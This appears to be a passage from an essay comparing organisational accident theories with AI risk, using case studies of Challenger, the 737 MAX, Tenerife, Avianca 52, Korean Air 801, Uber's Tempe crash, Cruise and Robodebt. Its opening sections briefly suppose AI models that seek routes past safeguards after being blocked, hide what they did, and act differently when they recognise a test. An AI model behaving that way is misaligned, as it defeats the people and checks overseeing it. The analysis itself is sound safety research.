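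These replies establish that organisations still matter, but they don't change the calculation of how likely the safeguards are to fail together. A worker who props open a door wants to finish the job and does not usually search for a way past every other safeguard in the building. Banks do plan for people who search in that way, by not assuming that safeguards fail independently, and those who call AI a special case propose doing the same for AI. As Kroll and colleagues say, surprising behaviour alone proves nothing, but repeated attempts to get past a barrier are more than surprising. AI therefore seems to be a special case in one respect, which is that its safeguards deserve less trust than the same number of safeguards on a machine. How much less depends on what the particular model can do and tends to do. The theories of Turner, Vaughan and Rasmussen still apply to the people who decide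 whether to release it.

### What accident records should show

If AI is an ordinary hazardous technology, its accident records should resemble those of other hazardous technologies. Someone in the company will have known about the hazard, but a deadline or a reporting line will have kept the warning from affecting the decision. The model will have done roughly what its instructions and access allowed. Once the company repairs the fault, the same kind of accident should become rare.

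If AI is a special case, the records of some AI accidents should differ from those of other technology accidents. Staff will have taken the warnings seriously and the safeguards will have passed their tests, but the model will still have got past them. The logs should show that the model tried other routes after a barrier stopped it, hid what it did, or behaved differently when it appeared to recognise a test. After a repair, the same behaviour should recur by another route.

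Rushed schedules and ignored memos cannot settle the dispute, because investigators can find them in almost any organisation and they will probably turn up in both kinds of record. Better evidence would be what the model does after a barrier has stopped it, and how accident rates differ between companies. If carefully run companies have far fewer of these accidents than careless ones with similar models, the organisational theories explain most of the risk. If the rates are about the same, much more of the risk comes from the models.

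## Investigations of air and space accidents

Aviation and spaceflight have unusually full records of warnings that failed to change a decision. Aircraft carry recorders, and many countries give accident inquiries to an agency that neither runs nor regulates airlines, such as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States. Barkett and colleagues suggest a similar body for AI because the NTSB is independent of both the industry and the regulator and publishes its findings in full.

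### How an investigation works

Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashed normally leads the inquiry. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based, may each send a representative. Investigators first collect evidence from the flight data and cockpit voice recorders, radar and radio recordings, the wreckage, maintenance and training records, and interviews. They set out the facts before they analyse them, so that a reader who rejects the analysis can still use the facts.

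In the United States, the manufacturer and the airline lend the NTSB technical specialists, because few outsiders know the aircraft as well. The companies may not send lawyers, and their specialists have no vote on the conclusions. The board's members vote on a "probable cause", a short statement of what most directly produced the accident, and usually add contributing factors. They then address recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar accident, but cannot compel anyone to follow them.

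President Reagan appointed a special panel, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which took much of its evidence in public hearings. It found that the physical cause was a failed joint in the right-hand booster rocket, and in a separate chapter it called the decision to launch a contributing cause.

### Organisation: Challenger, 1986

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. According to the Presidential Commission, neither organisation expected hot gas to touch the rings. A test in 1977 showed that pressure, which was supposed to close the joint, bent it open instead, so the backup ring could lose contact with the steel. Engineers at Marshall objected in writing.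 In one memo they called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable", and the commission found no reply. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as one without a dependable backup, but managers at Marshall and Thiokol kept relying on the backup ring.

Gas first damaged a ring in flight in November 1981. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that at most 0.090 inches of a ring could burn away, and a laboratory test showed that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. This margin of about 5 per cent became the argument for continuing to fly. Then, on a flight in April 1985, gas burned away 0.171 inches of a primary ring in a nozzle joint, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and the ring never sealed.

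Managers blamed a leak test that was too weak to detect a badly seated ring, so they raised its pressure. But the test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. Thiokol and NASA knew of the connection but accepted more frequent damage to be more certain that each ring was in place.

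Warnings about the O-rings also weakened as they moved up through NASA. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far, and hot gas got past two primary rings in the joints between booster segments. An 18-page analysis warned that cold made such leaks more likely. Somebody reduced it to a one-page chart that called the risk acceptable and left out temperature, and this chart went to NASA's top-level review. After the nozzle O-ring failed, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for Challenger's last launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

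In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed the joint. When the commission asked Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the request, but staff entered the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch. The final review therefore did not list it as an open constraint.

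On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's Challenger launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's bench tests had shown that an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the joint opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. According to the Presidential Commission's reconstruction of a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. Their seal specialist, Roger Boisjoly, expected a cold ring to be too hard to fill the gap in time, but he could not quantify the danger when NASA officials asked him to. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F.

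George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He is usually quoted as saying, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the commission that the quotation was out of context.

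Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and was away for thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again against launching, using sketches and photographs, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour of it. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended the launch. Half an hour later Mulloy telephoned the shuttle programme's manager about rough seas in the booster recovery area. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that matter resolved at his level.

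Lund testified that he changed his mind because the burden of proof had been reversed. Contractors normally had to show Marshall that they were ready to fly, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that they could not have proved it. Five of the six joints of this kind held the next morning, so a prediction that cold rings would fail would have been wrong about most of them, yet one failure was enough to kill the crew of seven. If NASA had asked for proof that the joints were safe at 26°F, the same data would have stopped the launch.

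### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the commission believed that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The first charge amounts to recklessness and the second to negligence.

Diane Vaughan first suspected that recklessness had caused the Challenger accident. She recalls that the production pressure, broken rules and cover-up described in the report pointed to "amorally calculating managers", and that the press turned this reading into accepted history. Her own research led her to call the accident a mistake rather than misconduct. She told Times Higher Education that actions she had thought were violations turned out to be fully consistent with NASA's rules.

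The testimony supports her. Mulloy took a launch constraint to mean that the evidence had to be reviewed before each flight, which made a waiver routine paperwork. The engineers had also accepted flying with damaged rings until the evening before the launch, and even the chart that Boisjoly presented that night gave reasons for continuing to fly in ordinary temperatures. The managers had some reason to think the rings would seal in the cold, because one had done so in two tests at 30°F, though in a test rig rather than a real joint.

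But Vaughan's claim about the rules is too broad. The Presidential Commission noted that NASA required its centres to report launch constraints to the programme's managers, and Marshall had not done so. Boisjoly's account, published by the Online Ethics Center, also makes the decision to launch hard to see as an innocent mistake. He recalled that Mason asked in a low voice, "Am I the only one who wants to fly?" He also thought the reasons the managers listed for launching supported a delay. In a hostile review, *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson accuses Vaughan of reducing the decision to routine business by administrators following bureaucratic habit.

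The two readings fit different periods. For 1981 to 1985, the documents mostly support Vaughan, because dozens of people signed off on slowly increasing damage and gave technical reasons each time. The night before the launch looks more like a gamble, at least by the Thiokol managers, who had just heard their own specialists oppose the launch and reversed the recommendation without any new flight data. The commission concluded that they did so "to accommodate a major customer". But they were gambling only if they believed the danger was serious, and the only direct evidence of what they believed is what they said after the seven crew members had died.

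### Incentives and delegated oversight: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The aircraft carried two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

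According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing updated the 737 after Airbus announced a more efficient airliner, because an update was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The update needed larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled, and MCAS was meant to compensate. The first version acted only in rare, steep manoeuvres, needed a second signal to activate, and could move the horizontal tail by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the second signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again after a pilot had countered it. Boeing assessed each change as acceptable, but the final system was far more dangerous than the original.

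Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the new one without expensive simulator training. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required simulator training. Drawing attention to MCAS as a new and powerful function could therefore have cost Boeing a lot of money, and the pilots' manual did not describe it. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing offered regulators the system's record on a military tanker as sufficient evidence, although the two versions differed in important ways.

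The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the safety analysis and certification to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Delegation is practical because the manufacturer has the knowledge and the staff, and the regulator would need years to build up the same expertise. But these employees were checking work on which their employer's sales depended. According to Barkett and colleagues, the congressional investigation also found that FAA managers had overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns about the certification.

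Weak oversight is only part of the explanation, because some of the information the FAA received was false. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decide on pilot training about the conditions in which MCAS could activate. Prosecutors charged one of the two, and a jury acquitted him. An independent inspector with the same false information might have approved the same training. Ending delegation would not have solved that problem unless inspectors could also see Boeing's own test results and messages.

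The Indonesian investigators also found a near miss on the day before the first crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault with another crew. Those pilots switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, flew on and landed safely. Their written report left out the alarm that had shaken the control column throughout the flight, so the mechanics did not learn how serious the fault was.

### Communication: Tenerife and Avianca 52

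On 27 March 1977 a bomb at another airport diverted two Boeing 747s to Tenerife, in Spain's Canary Islands. One belonged to the Dutch airline KLM and the other to the American airline Pan Am. In thick fog, the KLM aircraft began its take-off while the Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other aviation accident.

The KLM captain had already started to advance the throttles once. His first officer told him that they did not yet have clearance, and the captain told him to ask for it. The controller gave them a route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. The first officer was still reading the route back when the captain began the take-off. The controller then told the crew to wait. At the same moment the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway, and the two transmissions interfered with each other.

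Avianca 52, a Colombian Boeing 707, ran out of fuel on 25 January 1990 while trying to land in New York in bad weather. Of the 158 people on board, 73 died. Controllers had kept the aircraft circling for well over an hour in total. Its first officer asked for "priority" and later said that it would run out of fuel if it had to go to Boston, its alternate airport. He never used the word "emergency", even when the captain told him to declare one after a failed landing attempt. Instead, he acknowledged the controller's heading and added that they were running out of fuel.

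| Words on the recording | What the speaker apparently meant | How the listener apparently took them |
|---|---|---|
| Tenerife controller: "You are cleared to the Papa beacon" | This is your route once you have taken off | The KLM captain took it as permission to go |
| KLM first officer: "We are now at take-off" | We are starting to roll | The controller thought the aircraft was waiting in position |
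| Tenerife controller: "OK", then "Stand by for take-off" | Do not move yet | The KLM crew heard "OK" clearly and interference after it |
| Avianca first officer: "We need priority" | We must land soon | Controllers heard a request that did not oblige them to clear the way |
| Avianca first officer: "We're running out of fuel" | We have minutes left | The controller heard a familiar complaint and sent the aircraft on a long circuit |

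Listeners ask for a repetition when a phrase makes no sense, but each of these phrases had a reasonable second meaning, so nobody noticed a misunderstanding or asked.

Rank also mattered at Tenerife. The KLM captain was the airline's chief instructor on the 747. As the aircraft gathered speed, the flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was off the runway. The captain answered with an emphatic yes, and neither the engineer nor the first officer pressed the point. The Spanish investigators named the captain's take-off without clearance as the fundamental cause, while the Dutch authorities put more weight on the mutual misunderstanding. Both used the same recordings and differed only in how they weighed the causes.

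For Avianca 52, the NTSB blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and for failing to communicate an emergency. It listed the FAA's traffic management and the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel as contributing factors. A common explanation for the first officer's choice of words is that the Spanish *prioridad* sounds more urgent than the English "priority". This is plausible, but nobody could ask him because he died in the crash. After Tenerife, aviation authorities reserved the word "take-off" for giving or cancelling permission to take off, an easy change that does not depend on anyone's courage or judgement.

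### Culture: Korean Air 801

Korean Air Flight 801 flew into a hill about three miles short of the airport on Guam, a US island in the Pacific, on 6 August 1997. The NTSB's *Controlled flight into terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) puts the death toll at 228 of the 254 people on board, while FlightGlobal puts it at 229. According to a letter from the NTSB, the figures differ because one passenger died more than 30 days after the crash, too late to count as a fatality under US rules.

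The crew were approaching at night in bad weather. The glide slope, a radio beam that guides pilots down at the right angle, was out of service, so they had to descend in steps and check their altitude at each one. The voice recorder captured them discussing whether the glide slope was working. They descended too early. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, the board found that the captain did not adequately brief and fly the approach, and that the first officer and flight engineer did not effectively monitor and cross-check him.

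Aerospace Online's *Flight Crew Blamed in 1997 Korean Air Crash in Guam* reports that the board also identified three contributing factors, none of them about Korean culture: the captain's fatigue, the airline's inadequate training, and the FAA's handling of a radar system that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low. The FAA had deliberately restricted the system and managed it poorly.

The cultural explanation became popular through Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Outliers* (2008), which includes a chapter called "The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes". Gladwell argued that Korean respect for rank led the junior officers to hint at the danger when they should have stated it. For example, the flight engineer remarked that the weather radar had helped them a lot, which Gladwell read as a veiled warning about the approach.

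In 2013 the blog *Ask a Korean!* criticised this account, arguing that Gladwell had quoted the cockpit conversation selectively. The flight engineer was 57 and the captain 42, so Korean respect for age should have made it easier for the engineer to speak up. About six seconds before impact, the first officer explicitly proposed abandoning the landing rather than hinting at it, but by then it was too late.

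A 1994 NTSB study covered 37 major accidents of American airlines in which the crew's actions played a part. It found that in 31 of them, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge one another's errors. If this failure is common among American crews, finding it in a Korean cockpit is poor evidence of a specifically Korean cause. Deference may still have contributed, as it seems to have done among the Dutch crew at Tenerife. But Flight 801 alone cannot show that a crew from another country would have flown the approach better. Fatigue, poor training and a disabled warning system are enough to explain much of what happened.

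### What case reports can and cannot show

A good case report shows how a cause led to an accident, which a survey or a table of accident rates cannot do. Investigators can trace the warning about cold before the Challenger launch from an 18-page analysis to a one-page chart, and can hear the crew at Tenerife begin take-off after receiving only a route clearance. The details also indicate where someone could have interrupted the sequence of events, for example by asking Thiokol's engineers directly whether they agreed.

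Like the inquiries behind Turner's theory, case reports leave out the occasions when the same conditions did no harm, a problem researchers call selection on the outcome. For example, the NTSB found that crews had failed to challenge errors in 31 of 37 accidents. If crews also fail to do so on 10 per cent of safe flights, an accident is about 46 times as likely when they fail to challenge errors. If the share on safe flights is 80 per cent, an accident is only about 1.3 times as likely. The 37 investigations are equally consistent with both possibilities.

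The managers in the Challenger teleconference made the same mistake with their own data. The Presidential Commission showed that they compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious link between temperature and damage. The link is clear when the undamaged flights are included.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
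|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because a cutoff between cold and warm flights chosen after seeing the data can be placed where the pattern looks strongest. But the planned launch was more than 25 degrees colder than any before it, and the existing records already contained evidence for caution.

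Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about little-known historical events and judge how likely various endings had been. Those who knew the real ending rated it as more likely than those who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Accident investigators, too, always know the outcome when they judge how predictable it was.

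William Lucas, Marshall's director, told the commission that he would have had a different attitude before the launch if he had had "the advantage" of the testimony he had since heard. That is probably true, but the testimony was about an accident that had already happened. One safeguard against hindsight is to ask whether a criticism relies only on information that people had at the time. The criticism that nobody plotted all 24 flights meets this test, because the figures were available. The criticism that managers should have recognised Boisjoly's warning as the decisive one is weaker. He could not quantify it, and judging the managers fairly would also require knowing how many equally worried engineers had been wrong before earlier launches.

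Investigators' assumptions also affect which causes they identify. A historical volume from NASA (2006) compares three official reports. The one on the 1967 Apollo fire blamed poor engineering alone. The Challenger report added the launch decision, schedule pressure and a weak safety system. The report on the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia gave social causes the same weight as technical ones, partly because Vaughan urged the investigators to do so. The Columbia report therefore does not independently confirm her theory.

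## Investigations of automated driving and automated benefit decisions

Automated systems have no dedicated investigator comparable to the agencies that investigate air accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. A law firm reviewed Cruise's conduct after one of the company's robotaxis dragged an injured woman along a street in 2023. An Australian royal commission examined Robodebt, a government scheme that demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not lawfully owe it. These bodies had very different powers, which affected what they could find out.

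### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The timeline below comes from the car's data, published in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

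| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Alternately standing still and travelling along the next lane |
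| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Ended the delay, sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

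The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software did not correctly predict her path. It based its predictions on an object's type and previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no record of movement. When a classification lasted long enough for a prediction, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane, not across it. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

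Uber had added the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false detections of hazards would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm sounded to prompt her. Afterwards the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision without exceeding set limits on how strongly it braked and how quickly the braking built up. Otherwise it sounded the alarm and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

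Without the delay, the car would have begun to brake 1.2 seconds before the impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph if it had stayed within both limits, or at a little over 20 mph with the quicker build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash. Predicting her path sooner would have helped much more. In Uber's own simulation of its revised software, the car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and stopped in time.

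Uber made two separate decisions about emergency braking, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe combine when they write that engineers turned off the emergency brake. Uber restricted its own software's braking because of false alarms. It also arranged for the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. The NTSB's findings do not include the motive Zwetsloot and Dafoe give, which is impressing a new chief executive.

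The factory system would probably have saved Herzberg. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movement, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but when a British research centre tested the same model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its radars.

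### Uber's organisation

NTSB investigators found that Uber's self-driving unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. The head of operations oversaw safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management. The unit also had no safety management system, meaning formal arrangements for finding, assigning, controlling and reviewing risks.

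Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and removed the second person so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no colleague was in the car to notice if the operator looked away for other reasons.

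Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even these few checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, though it could have concluded that the job itself made people inattentive. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. People who supervise a system that rarely fails stop watching it closely, and the better the system works, the less likely they are to notice a failure.

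Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, adds that Uber's staff had no authority to halt testing if they thought the cars were unsafe. His source is a press report, but the NTSB's record is consistent with his claim. Uber introduced a procedure that let any employee request a suspension of testing, but only after the crash.

Outside oversight was also weak. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a self-driving car with a person inside. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked only for voluntary self-assessments, which it did not approve or reject. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make these assessments compulsory and evaluate them.

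Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and a top speed of 25 mph. It expected to complete a safety management system by 2024. It sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020, so there is no way to know whether the reforms would have lasted.

### The operator and the moral crumple zone

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

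Prosecutors charged only the operator. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

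The operator in Tempe fits this description only partly, because she had real control over the car that night. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The operator's phone was streaming a television programme against company rules, and earlier in the trip she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Elish's idea better describes her position within the company. She had no say when Uber removed the second operator, disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking and programmed the silent one-second delay, and all three decisions made the company more dependent on her attention.

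Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk is to imagine one person behaving better. It gives different results for the crash and for the test programme. A more attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg. But Uber had 254 operators in Tempe alone, in a job known to erode attention, and sooner or later another of them would probably have looked away at the wrong moment. The prosecution could deter individual operators from using their phones, but it did not change how Uber or its competitors designed the job.

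### Macrae's five domains

Macrae wanted to develop a general framework for failures of autonomous systems from this one crash. He collected 48 public documents: 18 from the NTSB's investigation, seven from Uber and its reviewers, and 23 press reports. He labelled everything in them that seemed relevant to the crash, then compared the labels, merged similar ones and repeated the process until the categories accounted for the patterns of failure in the documents. Finally, he compared the result with existing theories, including those of Perrow, Turner and Vaughan, and arranged 24 patterns of failure in five domains. The table gives one example from each domain.

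| Domain | Where the risk comes from | Example from the Uber case | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the parts depend on each other | A wrong label prevented a correct prediction, which prevented early braking | NTSB |
| Organisational | How people arrange and supervise the work | The operator got no alert when the car found a hazard and delayed its response | NTSB |
| Technological | What the equipment can and cannot do | The software discarded an object's past positions when it changed the label | NTSB |
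| Epistemic | What people know or fail to learn about the system | Near misses, including a test car driving on the pavement, waited days for review | Press |
| Cultural | Shared values and assumptions | Managers pursued miles driven, a poor measure of technical progress | Mostly press |

Macrae's evidence is stronger for the first three domains, where he drew mainly on data and documents that federal investigators had examined. For the epistemic and cultural domains, he relied more on journalists, who often quoted unnamed employees. Those employees may well have been right, but people who talk to a reporter after a fatal crash are not a typical sample of the staff.

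The domains also overlap. The delay in braking appears under structural risk, because it let a small problem grow, and again under technological risk, because it muted a warning. Another analyst could sort the same facts differently. Macrae also coded the documents with the older theories in mind, so finding patterns that resemble those theories does not independently confirm them.

Macrae calls his framework "necessarily provisional". The 24 patterns are a reasonable checklist for a company about to test a new system, because one crash can show that a pattern is possible and how it worked in that case. Establishing how common the patterns are, which matter most, or whether companies without accidents have them too would require evidence beyond one crash.

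### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and drove away. The impact threw her in front of a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to those by pulling over out of traffic. So it moved off again and dragged her for about 20 feet.

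Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told officials about the accident. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's review with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators. According to the review, Cruise's leaders concentrated on correcting early news stories that wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first impact, and one executive wrote that night that the company was "under siege". Cruise had a video within minutes of the accident that proved the stories wrong.

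At 3:45 the next morning an engineer messaged colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed, and the senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. They decided not to correct their public statement. Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters until well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, and showed them a video that ended before the dragging.

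Officials learned different amounts, depending on which meeting they attended.

- The mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles had separate video calls that morning. Cruise staff played or tried to play the full 45-second video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it. They did not mention the dragging, and nobody asked about it. NHTSA did receive a copy of the video within hours.
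- The city's transport, police and fire departments saw the video without interruptions that afternoon. They noticed the dragging and asked about it.
- The Public Utilities Commission received a telephone call that left out the dragging. A Cruise employee recalled offering to show the video, but the official he spoke to denied this under oath. The commission received the video on 19 October, with a written account that described the car pulling over but not the dragging.

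Staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. But in their notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA call, they described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". They therefore knew which fact mattered most and left officials to discover it.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of what a regulated company owes the government and the public. It wrote that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators.

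Cruise's failure differs from the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA, where a warning lost its force as it passed up through the organisation. News of the dragging reached Cruise's leaders within hours, but the company did not reliably pass it on to its regulators. Information also got lost between departments. The executive who briefed the mayor's office said she had not known about the dragging, although colleagues had discussed it that morning.

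On 24 October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision. It later cut 24 per cent of its staff. Carscoops reports that nine senior figures left, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt. Fortune (2024) reported in January that the Justice Department and the financial regulator were both investigating, and that Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle allegations of a cover-up that could lead to a fine of $1.5 million.

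The Justice Department announced in November 2024 that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA to influence a federal investigation. The report had left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more lenient reading, although companies also sign such agreements to avoid a trial. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

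In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo, another robotaxi company, after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta without injuring anyone. Waymo updated its software in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations afterwards. Waymo filed a recall in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. Investigating near misses avoids one weakness of the Uber and Cruise inquiries, which could begin only after someone had been hurt.

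### Robodebt

The Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, between 2015 and 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The scheme relied on income averaging. Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only annual figures. The scheme divided the annual income by 26, treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, and compared it with what they had reported.

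Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each one, including those when she earned nothing. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid A$450 each fortnight. She gets a demand for A$5,850 although she owes nothing. The method is reliable only for people with a steady income, and many people on benefits do not have one.

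Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 cases a year and usually sought pay records from employers when the figures did not match. The automated scheme sent as many as 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes payslips from years earlier, and if they did not, the scheme could rely on the averaged figure. This reversed the burden of proof, as had happened on the night before the Challenger launch.

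Officials received several warnings that the method was unlawful. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging in this way did not comply with the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal nevertheless stated that the law did not need to change. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected that finding.

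From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so the rulings never reached a higher court, where a decision would have been public and binding on other cases. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded in draft advice that the method was unlawful, but the Department of Social Services did not have the advice finalised. The government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

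According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment on a class action, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money, added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

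Robodebt was simple automation and used no machine learning. Its central calculation was a division that anyone could check with a calculator, so the case cannot show how opaque or unpredictable models fail. It is also a borderline case of an accident, because officials meant to send the letters and some had been warned that the debts might be unlawful.

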